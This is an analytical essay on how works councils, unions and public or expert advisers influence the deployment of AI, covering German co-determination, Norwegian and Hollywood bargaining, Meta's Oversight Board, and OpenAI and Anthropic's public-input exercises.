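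Deutsche Telekom is an unusually favourable setting for a works council. Nearly 80% of its staff belong to a union, the state owned almost a third of its shares in 2022, and its council has a committee of IT specialists. Councils in smaller companies often lack the time and knowledge to do more than react. Haipeter and colleagues describe Telekom's rules as still in a learning phase a year after the signing, and ask for more research on how they work in practice.

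But some of the methods have spread. HIIG's *Between experimentation spaces and traffic light systems* (2023) reports interviews in which worker representatives elsewhere described similar risk categories, checklists and limited pilot projects. They also complained that suppliers kept details secret, that management told them too little, and that AI sometimes arrived unnoticed in standard software packages. In global projects, the managers they dealt with might work abroad and know nothing about German co-determination.

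These councils might have won the same terms through consultation alone, because limits on performance data may cost employers very little. Brenscheidt, who advises employers, says that these limits are often the council's deepest concern and can usually be negotiated without restricting legitimate operations. In the worked example of an employer choosing between two versions of a system, a right to be consulted could secure safeguards with costs this low. Solvay also signed an AI agreement with a European Works Council that had no veto. The veto should matter most when an employer buys software to monitor individual workers.

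### Does a veto over monitoring protect jobs?

A council has no veto over job cuts, but it could in principle use its veto over monitoring to bargain about them. Freeman and Lazear reported that some German councils traded other legal rights for money. Brenscheidt notes that councils are already negotiating AI alongside restructuring and redundancies.

The conciliation committee limits how much a works council can gain by offering its consent in return for a promise to keep staff. The committee can set terms for monitoring, but it can't order the employer to make that promise. An employer that refuses the trade will therefore eventually get a ruling on the software alone. Until then, the council's leverage comes mainly from delay and from the chance that the committee will impose terms the employer dislikes.

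In an invented example, a company wants to introduce software that would let it cut 40 jobs costing €5,000 a month each. Each month of delay would cost it €200,000, so a six-month dispute would cost €1.2 million. The company would do better to keep 15 of the 40 people for an extra year, at a cost of €900,000, if this secured consent immediately. It would not agree to keep all 40 permanently, because that would cancel the savings. If the committee could rule within two months, the delay would cost only €400,000, enough to pay six people for a year. Such a veto can soften or postpone job cuts, but it is unlikely to prevent profitable ones.

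The research that Haipeter and colleagues review suggests that councils seldom make this trade. Works councils in logistics and manufacturing used their rights to limit performance monitoring through wearable devices and digital assistance systems, but accepted the efficiency savings from these technologies as the basis of the compromise. Nearly 100 companies took part in a union project to help councils deal with digitalisation, and about 20 reached agreements, which mainly gave councils a right to participate in later projects. Many councils also believe that their company must automate to stay competitive, so they may not want to obstruct automation even where they could.

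A working paper by Doellgast and her co-authors finds that negotiations over AI are more effective when employers cannot easily avoid them and workers have support for acting collectively. A company that can move its customer service to a contractor abroad does not have to concede much to get a German works council's consent. This would help explain why workers can have a strong legal right but little influence over jobs.

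The Weizenbaum survey also provides some evidence on who benefits from productivity gains. Among companies that used AI and reported higher productivity, 82% of managers said they used the gains to improve products and reduce errors, 70% to reduce overtime, 47% to make work less intense and 40% to cut staff. Managers could give several answers, so a company may have reduced both overtime and jobs. Across the whole sample, about two thirds of managers and council members saw no effect of AI on employment, while about a third saw a slight fall.

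These figures would be encouraging if companies without works councils were much more likely to cut staff, but the survey did not include any. Research on robots in German plants did compare plants with and without councils, but it doesn't show whether the veto over monitoring or the councils' other rights protected jobs.

A separate survey of works council members gave more positive results on jobs. *Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?* (Pusch, Kudic and Agyepong, 2026) analysed data from the WSI, a research institute close to the unions. Many council members said that AI had reduced the workload, whereas other digital technologies had more often increased it. Overall, jobs increased slightly over two years. The paper's conclusion covers only the early stages of AI use. A growing company may also buy AI and hire people at the same time, so the extra jobs may not be due to either the AI or the works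 council.

### Employers' complaints about delay

Employers mostly accept that staff need some protection from monitoring, but object to how long it takes to agree on it. PwC says the veto often causes delays. Ralf Wintergerst, president of the digital industry association Bitkom (2026), argues that German labour law dates largely from the 1950s and does not suit ever shorter innovation cycles. Brenscheidt complains more specifically that every retrained model could set off another round of negotiations. If a supplier changes its software every two months and each round takes three months, the company will never catch up.

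No one appears to have measured how long AI negotiations take or how much delay works councils cause. Genz and colleagues suggest delay only as a possible explanation for their results. Managers in the Weizenbaum survey named data protection risks and poor data quality as their greatest difficulties with AI. Some of those difficulties would remain even if works councils had no rights.

Deutsche Telekom has the best practical answer to the complaint. Its council used to prepare a separate agreement for every new digital tool. Now a common set of rules covers all of them, and management submits a profile of each new system. If the council has no concerns about the profile, the company can proceed without reopening the general agreement. Haipeter and colleagues report that this speeds up the introduction of technology, though they give no times.

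Brenscheidt recommends much the same to other employers. He says an agreement should cover categories of use instead of named products, and should require negotiation for major changes but only notice and a short review for minor updates. He also reports that negotiations are shorter when companies explain AI to the council before proposing a particular system. Much of the delay may therefore be avoidable without changing the law. But a company can't adopt such a procedure without the council's cooperation, and a small company may find it excessive for two or three tools.

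In July 2026, the governing coalition promised in the Bundesregierung's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026) to make it simpler and quicker to introduce software and updates "in line with" works councils' rights. It asked employers and unions to propose changes by mid-October. Ernesto Klengel, who directs a labour law institute at a union-linked foundation, read the promise as leaving the veto intact, but acknowledged in the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Koalitionsausschuss* (2026) that others could read it differently. He argued that Germany should treat its AI agreements as an advantage, because other countries want to adopt something similar.

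In September, employers asked for more, calling for limits on works councils' involvement in certain cases so that companies could act more freely in crises and restructurings, according to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). The metalworkers' union IG Metall rejected the proposals the next day, as dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026) reports. In December, the main employers' and union federations agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on the role of co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

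Others want stronger rights. The Federal Council, which represents Germany's states, has called for works councils to have a more reliable say over employee data, particularly where employers use AI, according to heise online's *Digitalization & AI*. Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, argues that works councils are doing their best but that Germany will also need standards that apply across companies. Such standards could spare each council from negotiating the same limits on performance data, and would cover workplaces without one.

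Workers would lose little if minor updates went through after a short review, as long as the existing limits on data still applied. They would lose more from faster conciliation over new systems. A council that hopes to trade its consent for jobs can offer the employer little except an earlier start, which would be worth less if conciliation were faster.

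## Union bargaining over AI: Norwegian call centres and Hollywood writers

Unlike German works councils, unions in Norway and Hollywood have no legal veto over technology that can monitor staff, but both have won written limits on how employers use AI. The Norwegian union relied on a regulator, while the Hollywood writers went on strike.

### Similar call centres in Germany and Norway

*Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (2023), by Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady, compares call centres at two similar telecommunications companies in different countries. Algorithmic management means using software to direct, monitor or evaluate staff. Because the companies do much the same work, the comparison helps to show how national law affects bargaining. But with only one company in each country, differences in how they are managed could also explain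 the results, and a case study of this kind can't measure effects on pay or jobs.

Greco's *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers* (2023), a summary from Cornell University, describes a case in Norway in which management introduced AI software that increased surveillance and a video system that could record workers' computer screens. The union objected, and when the two sides could not reach a compromise, it went to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, which ruled that the monitoring system was illegal. The ruling led management to resume negotiations.

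*Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the International Labour Organization (ILO), reports that the union obtained agreements restricting video monitoring and speech analytics, which is software that analyses customer calls. The union also joined a taskforce that limited how far an AI speech tool could be used to identify how individuals performed. Management also consulted the union about a training platform that looks for gaps in workers' skills.

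The German company is very probably Deutsche Telekom, whose agreements match Greco's description. Its limits are more detailed than the Norwegian ones. Managers may see performance figures only for groups of at least five people. Employees can see their own figures and decide whether to share them with their team leader, who is not allowed to ask for them. Other rules govern when and for how long team leaders may listen to calls, and bar the company from using its videoconferencing software to measure working time.

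Telekom's agreements also cover jobs. Under a 2010 agreement, the company should use automation to reduce subcontracting first, and must retrain its own employees for new jobs if automation affects theirs. Telekom bargains with the union ver.di as well as its works council, which may partly explain why its workers won more than limits on data. The agreement protects them partly at the expense of subcontractors' staff, who have no say in it.

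### What Norwegian representatives can and cannot block

Norwegian union representatives have a right to discuss monitoring, but the sources on the Norwegian rules describe no right to refuse the monitoring itself. Where a collective agreement applies, a manager must discuss a camera with the representatives before installing it, according to the trade-union news site FriFagbevegelse. Workers can also object under European privacy rules, and the employer must then document why it needs the camera. The Data Protection Authority says that objections from several employees make it harder for the employer to go ahead.

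The law sets firmer limits. Under certain conditions, employers may examine work email accounts, employees' areas on the company network and company-provided equipment, but the law prohibits further monitoring of electronic communications, according to L&E Global's *Norwegian Data Protection Authority's Guide on Monitoring Employees' Use of Electronic Equipment*. Employers must also assess whether a new tool would amount to surveillance. These protections apply with or without a works council and regardless of the employer's size. Eurofound's *Norway* (2023), which cites the Working Environment Act's chapter on control measures, lists no minimum company size.

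A union's complaint can end with the employer switching a system off, but this does not give the union even a limited veto, because the authority makes the decision. The authority considers whether the monitoring is lawful, not whether the workers accept it. A union could complain about software that records screens, but it would have little basis for a complaint about a chatbot that took over half the calls and recorded nothing about staff.

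The Norwegian remedy is stronger than a French suspension in one respect, because an employer that loses must change the monitoring itself, not just consult about it. Managers who want a lawful replacement then have good reason to agree its terms with the people most likely to complain.

Doellgast told Greco that the German approach seems more efficient, because the works council can negotiate without first going to a regulator. But Norway's data protection laws cover all workers, while many Germans have a weak works council or no collective agreement. A call-centre agent at a small German contractor may therefore benefit less from the German veto than a Norwegian agent does from a law that gives representatives no veto.

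Bargaining can also create a veto that the law does not provide. The Swedish mining company Boliden uses a wifi system to locate workers underground for safety. Doellgast and colleagues report that local agreements gave the workers anonymous identification numbers. The company can reveal a name only in an emergency, and a union representative has to enter the password, so the union controls the use that worried its members.

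These successes came in countries with strong unions, but Lloyd and Payne (2023), who compared banking unions in Norway and the UK, note that even relatively powerful unions have often struggled to influence technology. Nordic employers may be more willing than most to consult staff informally, but informal consultation was not enough to settle the dispute in the Norwegian call centres.

### What the writers won in 2023

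The Writers Guild of America (WGA) negotiates for film and television writers with an alliance of the major studios. In 2023, it demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, serve as source material or train on writers' work, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. When the strike began, the studios were offering only annual meetings about technology, according to the Authors Guild. The strike lasted 148 days, Coyle (2023) reported for the Associated Press, and ended with a contract that included a new article on generative AI.

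The full text of the agreement, published by the WGA (2023), combines firm obligations with much weaker promises.

| Subject | Term in the 2023 agreement | What it obliges studios to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | A writer who reworks an unpublished AI draft counts as its first writer | Pay at least the full minimum fee |
| Credit | An unpublished AI draft is not source material | Leave AI out when deciding credit |
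| Disclosure | Writers must know when AI produced material they receive | Tell them |
| Use by writers | No writer has to use AI to write | Accept a refusal |
| Training on scripts | Both sides reserve their legal rights | Nothing specific |
| Studios' own plans | Meetings at least twice a year if the WGA asks | Meet and discuss, but not agree |

Under the writers' agreement, anything AI writes does not count as "literary material", the contract's term for writers' work. The article on AI does not expressly forbid a studio to generate a script, but it removes much of the financial reason for doing so. The agreement is therefore narrower than Doellgast and colleagues' summary of it, which is that AI cannot write or rewrite scripts.

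Studios pay much less for revising a script than for writing the original, as Harvard Law School's *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains. If an original screenplay cost $100,000 and a rewrite $40,000 (invented figures), a studio could save $60,000 by generating a poor first draft and hiring a writer to "revise" it. The agreement requires the studio to pay that writer at least the minimum for a whole screenplay, plus the extra payment due when a studio supplies no other material. A second writer who revises the first writer's version gets the ordinary rewrite fee. The studio also may not publish an AI story just to present it as existing source material.

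This protects the fee for each script, but not the amount of work. If AI drafts cut a job from 20 weeks to 12, a writer paid by the week loses eight weeks' pay without the studio breaking the AI terms. Staffing rules elsewhere in the contract protect better against that. Some series, for instance, must employ two writers besides the showrunner during production, however much AI the studio uses.

The rule against compulsory use gives every writer a personal veto over writing with a chatbot. The studio has a veto too, because a writer needs its consent to use AI and must follow its policies. Studios can still require software that doesn't produce written material, such as a plagiarism checker. Many writers move from one project to the next, so a writer who refuses AI may worry about not getting another job, and it would be hard to prove that the refusal was the reason.

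### How the terms have worked, and what changed in 2026

Disclosure depends on studios being honest. *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a WGA guide for members, says the duty to disclose extends to notes on a script, but a writer who receives three pages of notes can't easily tell whether a person wrote them. The WGA asks members to report any AI they encounter at work. It also ran an online session on their rights in December 2025, according to WGA West, its western branch.

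No arbitration ruling on the AI terms appears to have been published. Studios may be complying, the two sides may be settling disputes privately, or writers may not be noticing violations. The union has since found problems the 2023 text did not mention. WGA's *Know Your Rights*, updated in November 2026, advises writers to refuse AI transcription when they pitch an idea, because the transcript would amount to free written work.

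Much of the union's public activity concerns training AI on writers' work, which the contract left open. In December 2024, the union wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney and Netflix, urging them to stop AI developers from taking writers' work. In October 2026, it joined court briefs supporting *The New York Times* against Microsoft and OpenAI. The union would have had less need for the courts' help if it had won a ban on training in 2023.

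The union and the studios reached their next agreement without a strike, after about three weeks of talks (Fortune, 2026). It keeps the 2023 terms and adds a requirement that a studio notify the union in writing if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system (WGA, 2026). The union can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers.

The clause requires the studio to give notice and then hold a discussion, but not to get anyone's consent or pay writers. It sets no deadline for the notice, so the studio may give it after signing. The clause applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and the AI system is available to the public. A studio could therefore let its parent company train on its scripts, or build a private writing tool from them, without giving notice.

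The union had other priorities in 2026. Its health fund was under strain from rising medical costs and a shrinking industry, and the WGA expects the deal to bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* says the union accepted a four-year term to get those contributions. The union may have decided that healthcare mattered more than a stronger AI clause, or been unable to win both. The agreement, including its rules on AI, runs until May 2030.

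### When negotiation over AI succeeds

Doellgast and colleagues looked for patterns in cases from Europe, the Americas, Asia and Africa. They conclude that negotiation works best when employers cannot easily move work elsewhere, when workers have strong support for acting together (from legal rights, for example, or from members willing to strike), and when different groups of workers back one another.

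Which condition matters most depends on the issue. Protecting jobs depends mostly on collective voice and on limiting the employer's ability to replace or outsource staff. Limiting surveillance depends more on voice and solidarity, because employers monitor people in routine and outsourced jobs most closely. Pay and conditions for the contractors who label data for AI companies depend on solidarity and on rules that make it harder to drop them.

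Hollywood fits this account well. One agreement covers the major studios, so none of them can avoid the AI terms by hiring writers under a different agreement. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike during the writers' dispute. Its leaders said the studios "made zero movement on AI" before the strike. After 118 days, the union won a requirement that studios get actors' consent for digital replicas and pay them the same for a replica's performance as for their own. Actors got weaker protection against performers generated entirely by AI, which the studios were not yet using.

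A South Korean case shows that even outsourced workers can sometimes stop job cuts. In December 2023, KB Bank planned to drop two call-centre contractors, which would have put 240 people out of work. The workers' union attributed the plan to a 30% fall in customer calls and messages after the bank introduced AI chatbots. The union set up a protest tent outside the bank and won support from politicians, the public and the union of the bank's permanent staff. The bank kept both contracts. This account relies on an interview with the president of the call-centre workers' union.

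The threat of a strike can be enough to win protection from AI layoffs. At the American publisher Ziff Davis, 92% of a union group of 62 editorial workers pledged to walk out on Amazon's Prime Day, a big day for shopping articles. Four days before the deadline, they won a contract that bans layoffs due to generative AI. Infopro's copy editors in France got no such protection from their court-ordered consultation. But an employer can avoid a ban on layoffs "due to" AI by naming another cause, as it can on New York's layoff form.

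### The trouble with studying winners

The ILO paper cannot show how often this kind of bargaining succeeds. Its researchers found cases through conferences and recommendations from people they already knew, and conducted 19 interviews, mostly with worker representatives. A union that won an AI agreement is more likely to speak at a conference than one that tried and failed, so the paper's cases probably overrepresent successes.

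The paper also includes setbacks. A South African court stopped a bank workers' strike over job cuts. Their union later won redeployment and severance pay, but it could not bargain over the technology. Content moderators in Kenya had formed a union but had no collective agreement when the research ended. These cases make the paper more useful, but there are too few of them to estimate a success rate. The three conditions also come from Doellgast's 2022 book, so the cases illustrate an existing theory more than they test it.

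Databases of union contracts do not solve the problem, because they contain only the clauses that unions won. A better study would begin with every contract due to expire in a given year, record what each union demanded on AI, and follow all the negotiations to the end. It would also need to account for how hard the workers are to replace, since scarce workers might have won the same terms without a strike.

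The writers' dispute avoids part of this problem because the same studios went from offering annual meetings to accepting binding rules on pay and credit within a few months, with no change in the law. The strike was also about pay, and most accounts come from unions or their allies, but it is hard to believe the studios would have moved so far without the strike.

### Do rights matter less than power?

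There is a good case that workers can change how AI is deployed without a statutory veto. German works councils all have the same veto over monitoring, yet about half of those surveyed have to fight for even their legal rights. American writers have no statutory veto, but they control whether they use AI to write. Bargaining can also cover money and jobs, which most consultation rights and the German veto leave to the employer.

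The Norwegian case suggests that legal rights can matter more than bargaining power. The union was established and well organised but could not persuade management to change the monitoring, and it took a legal ruling to do so. Much of what looks like bargaining power also depends on legal rights. The South African strike failed in court, and American unions can demand information to enforce their contracts because federal labour law entitles them to it. Using a right also costs workers less than striking. A German works council loses no wages when it refuses its consent, whereas the Hollywood writers struck for nearly five months.

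Union power also depends on the employer needing the workers, and AI can reduce that need. The studios could not replace their writers with software in 2023, and Doellgast and colleagues note that AI could not yet fully replace actors either. Voice actors were already more exposed, because cloned voices were good enough to use. As AI improves, a strike by people whose work it can do costs the employer less, and the union's next contract is likely to be weaker. A statutory veto does not weaken this way, although legislators can repeal it. Unions that are strong now therefore have reason to seek long-lasting protections, such as minimum staffing or a rule that AI must not make a job cheaper, while employers still need their members.

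## Outside advice on how AI models behave: Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies also take advice from people who do not work for them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds a board of outsiders that reviews its decisions about posts. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked members of the public how their chatbots should behave. All three companies did this voluntarily, so the advisers depend on the company's goodwill even more than a works council does.

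### Meta's Oversight Board: orders on posts, advice on rules

Users who have exhausted Meta's appeals can ask the Oversight Board to review Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings unless doing so could break the law, according to the Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and how Meta enforces them, but Meta may reject these recommendations.

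In September 2026, the Board told Meta to take down Facebook deepfakes of two people, a councillor in Scotland and a Muslim campaigner, as Constantin reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (2026). Meta had decided to leave up the deepfake of the councillor, but the Board found that it contained hate speech against refugees. Meta had to obey the order but could refuse the Board's nine accompanying recommendations. A works council would have similar powers if it could cancel one agent's unfair score but only advise on the software that produced it.

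Meta has promised to answer every recommendation publicly within 60 days, according to its *Oversight Board recommendations*. Management will have to give European Works Councils a similar written reply, but Meta took on its duty voluntarily.

### How much of the advice Meta takes

The Oversight Board and Meta both publish success rates, but the rates measure different things. The first figure below comes from the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and the second from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*.

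| Who counts | Recommendations | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Oversight Board, to the end of 2024 | More than 300 | Implemented, in progress, or existing work according to Meta | 74% |
| Meta, to the end of 2025 | 326 | Meta has committed to implementing it or exploring whether it can | 80% |

Neither figure is the share of recommendations that Meta has fully carried out. The Board's count is more reliable because the Board asks Meta for proof of implementation, but that count also includes unfinished work.

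Meta's list of its replies covers 24 recommendations that it answered between January and 7 August 2026. Meta agreed to carry out 4 in full and 11 in part, was still assessing 3, said it was already doing 4, and refused 2. By Meta's own measure, 18 of the 24, or 75%, would count as successes, although the company had completed only 3. More will be completed, since some of the replies were recent.

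Seven of those replies, all dated 8 May, concerned misinformation and AI-generated content. Meta accepted none of these recommendations in full. It agreed in part to put invisible watermarks on what its own AI tools produce, to show users where AI content came from, and to invest in better detection. It refused to write separate rules for AI-generated content. Four months later, the Board called Meta's deepfake rules inadequate.

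The Board has had more success with other advice on AI. In 2024, Meta adopted its recommendation to label content that AI has created or altered. In April 2026, Meta fully accepted the Board's recommendation to check that the data used to train its hate-speech systems includes hateful uses of emojis. We cannot know whether Meta would have done these things anyway, and it has its own reasons to want filters that work.

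The Board had much less influence over the biggest recent change to Meta's automated moderation. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop scanning for less severe violations and focus its automated systems on content such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. In April, the Board made 17 recommendations related to the overhaul, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). In one, it asked Meta to assess how its new rules on hateful conduct might harm LGBTQIA+ people. Meta has to reply to recommendations within 60 days but does not have to decide on them by then, and its list, updated in August 2026, still showed this one as "assessing feasibility".

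The Board's advice on Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to posts, was better timed. It concerned the feature's expansion to other countries. The Board said that where the notes could themselves cause harm, Meta should not introduce them until it could show that it had dealt with the risk. In other cases, it advised Meta to stagger or delay the launch until tests showed that the safeguards were adequate. Meta partly accepted this guidance in June 2026. Community Notes is not an AI model, but the case shows how an adviser might delay the release of one. The method's weakness is that Meta decides when it has tested enough.

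Meta also pays for the Board. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, and it has since extended the funding through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). Dutch employers also pay their works councils' legal costs, but the law requires them to. Meta's funding gives the Board a reason not to antagonise the company, though the Board's language about deepfakes was firm. The Board now wants to look beyond posts, and in October 2026 it announced research on how platforms should use large language models for moderation, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The research will produce industry guidance that no company has to follow.

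### OpenAI compares its rules with public opinion

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI describes an attempt to find out where the public disagrees with the Model Spec. The company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States.

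OpenAI gave each participant between 5 and 20 invented chatbot requests on subjects where people might reasonably want different things. Participants ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. A difference between the rankings was a possible disagreement with the document, for example if participants put a blunt answer about a conspiracy theory first and the model put it third.

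People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is weak evidence that the public supports the Model Spec, because OpenAI chose the requests and its model had to interpret an often vague document. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings too, which could have inflated the agreement.

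OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model suggested changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants wanted a chatbot to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. Neither method asked participants whether they agreed with the final proposals.

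OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt. The company had said that the higher a rule's authority, the less likely the reviewers were to adopt a change to it. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by a software vendor, lists three results.

| Change | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed | Adopted | The old wording was ambiguous |
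| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Refused | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and product development |

The adopted change clarified a rule, while the other two would have loosened one. This resembles an employer consulting staff and then accepting the suggestions that are easy for it to adopt. But OpenAI had a reasonable argument for refusing tailored political content. A single leaflet written for one voter may seem harmless to participants, and they were not asked what would happen if a campaign sent out ten million of them.

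OpenAI used the same participants' views again to study why people prefer some answers to others. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 criteria for good answers, most of which participants had rated or written for particular requests. When they tested the criteria on pairs of new answers, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. They therefore predict the crowd's average ranking better than an individual's preferences, which is a problem for a company looking for a single default that suits everyone. The study produced a public dataset that outsiders can use to criticise OpenAI's models, but it did not commit OpenAI to changing anything.

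OpenAI's staff still write the Model Spec, its rules for how its models behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, a group from several departments approves it, and public feedback has led to many changes. In October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company writes the document and sets the limits within which developers and users direct the models.

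An earlier exercise gave the public more control over the topic. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked people what they most wanted to ensure in making AI safe for the public. Participants chose between pairs of statements and could add their own concerns, according to the Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", meaning that it had agreed to listen.

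### Anthropic trains a model on public principles

Anthropic's models learn partly from a "constitution", a set of written principles for their behaviour. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on possible principles and propose new ones. The researchers removed duplicates, merged similar statements and rewrote the most widely supported ones in the form that training required. They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the results.

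About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias than the other model on a test of stereotypes covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. These results are evidence against the worry that public input would make a model less capable, at least for the small research models of 2023. They do not show that the public would have preferred the resulting model, or that another 1,000 people would have written the same principles.

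Anthropic kept its own constitution rather than adopting the public's. Its March 2024 model card for Claude 3 reports one addition from the exercise, a principle on respecting the rights of disabled people. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, which it presented as its own vision for Claude (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). People outside the company contributed to it, but that is different from a public vote on its principles.

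Anthropic has since consulted far more people on a much broader question. In a study it published in March 2026, nearly 81,000 Claude users explained how they use AI, what they hope for and what they fear. Anthropic says in *Societal Impacts* that it uses its research findings to change Claude's behaviour. This is a looser commitment than Meta's promise to answer each recommendation. A user who asked for something in an interview cannot find out whether Anthropic considered it.

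### Who held which power

| Exercise | Who set the question | Who decided | Did the company owe reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board rulings | The Board, from appeals and Meta's referrals | The Board | No, it had to obey |
| Oversight Board recommendations | Mostly the Board | Meta | Yes, by its own promise |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | No, though it gave some |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic and its partner, with additions from participants | Anthropic | No |
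| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | No |

None of these arrangements gave the advisers power to delay a model's release. The Board rules on posts that are already public, and participants in the other exercises had no further role after giving their answers, so a company could release its model before it had finished reading them. The French works councils that won suspensions could at least make a company wait.

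### How users differ from workers

Chatbot users have no elected representatives, no common employer and no court that will enforce a right to be consulted. The people OpenAI surveyed had no organisation through which to discuss the survey afterwards or object to how the company interpreted their answers. A works council, by contrast, can raise the same complaint at every meeting until management deals with it.

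Users can leave more easily than workers because they don't lose a salary when they switch chatbots. In Hirschman's terms, they have plenty of exit (the ability to leave) but little voice (a way to express complaints and seek change). Exit puts some pressure on a company but explains complaints poorly. If 2% of subscribers cancel in a month, the company cannot tell whether they disliked the political answers or the price. Leaving Facebook is harder than leaving a chatbot because a person's friends may stay.

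Some of the people most affected cannot avoid harm by leaving the service. The Scottish councillor would have suffered the same harm from the deepfake even without a Facebook account. People who do not use the service have no vote, like job applicants at a plant with a works council, and a company that surveys only its users will miss them.

Freeman and Lazear's best argument for consultation is that each side knows something the other does not, and this applies to users too. A company may have a record of the legal advice its chatbot gave a tenant, but not know that the tenant followed it and lost the flat. OpenAI's exercise collected little knowledge of this kind because participants judged invented conversations. Anthropic's interviews came closer by asking people about their own lives. The Oversight Board's procedure is the best at collecting such knowledge because each case begins with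 a real post and often with someone's complaint about it.

### Should outsiders have more than advice?

One argument for letting outsiders advise but not veto is that they may lack the expertise to decide. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether looser rules could allow mass manipulation and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. A survey participant comparing four answers could hardly have judged either. A company may also need to change a model's behaviour within hours of discovering a dangerous fault, and a panel with a veto would have to meet first.

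The panels are also too small and unrepresentative to bind everyone else. If a third of OpenAI's 1,000 participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries had about 37 each on average. Even a random sample of 37 people has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The requirement to read English would have excluded many people in some of those countries. Nobody elected these participants or can vote them out, as workers can with their works council members.

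These are good arguments against giving a survey panel a veto, but they don't justify leaving every other step to the company. Expertise is much more relevant to whether a chatbot's answer could help someone build a weapon than to how it should discuss abortion. OpenAI itself writes that on ethics and values, "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". The company's staff have no special authority on such questions beyond owning the model.

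The objection that consultation is too slow is also weaker for general rules than for emergencies. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. It could often publish a proposed change, allow a month for comments and still finish before the model was ready. If a panel is unrepresentative, the company that recruited it can recruit a more representative one.

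A more basic problem is that the company controls the advice process from beginning to end. It can choose questions on which it expects agreement, adopt the suggestions it already liked and then tell regulators that it has consulted the public. This can happen without bad faith, because staff who have spent months on a policy will naturally find the comments that support it more persuasive. The 80% agreement that OpenAI reported could be honestly calculated and still be very convenient for the company.

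The company could make several improvements and still keep the final decision. It could let participants choose some of the questions, as they did in 2023, and publish its reasons for each proposal it refuses. It could also ask participants whether its proposals reflect what they meant. OpenAI lists the lack of such a check among the limitations of its 2025 exercise. The check would not have been difficult to arrange, since 685 of the original participants came back for the *CoVal* study.

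A right to delay a release would make more sense for specialists than for a public panel. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They have the expertise survey participants lack, and their access should let them find problems before the public does. If they could delay a model for, say, two weeks after finding a serious fault, OpenAI would have to respond to them before releasing it, though it could still decide they were wrong.
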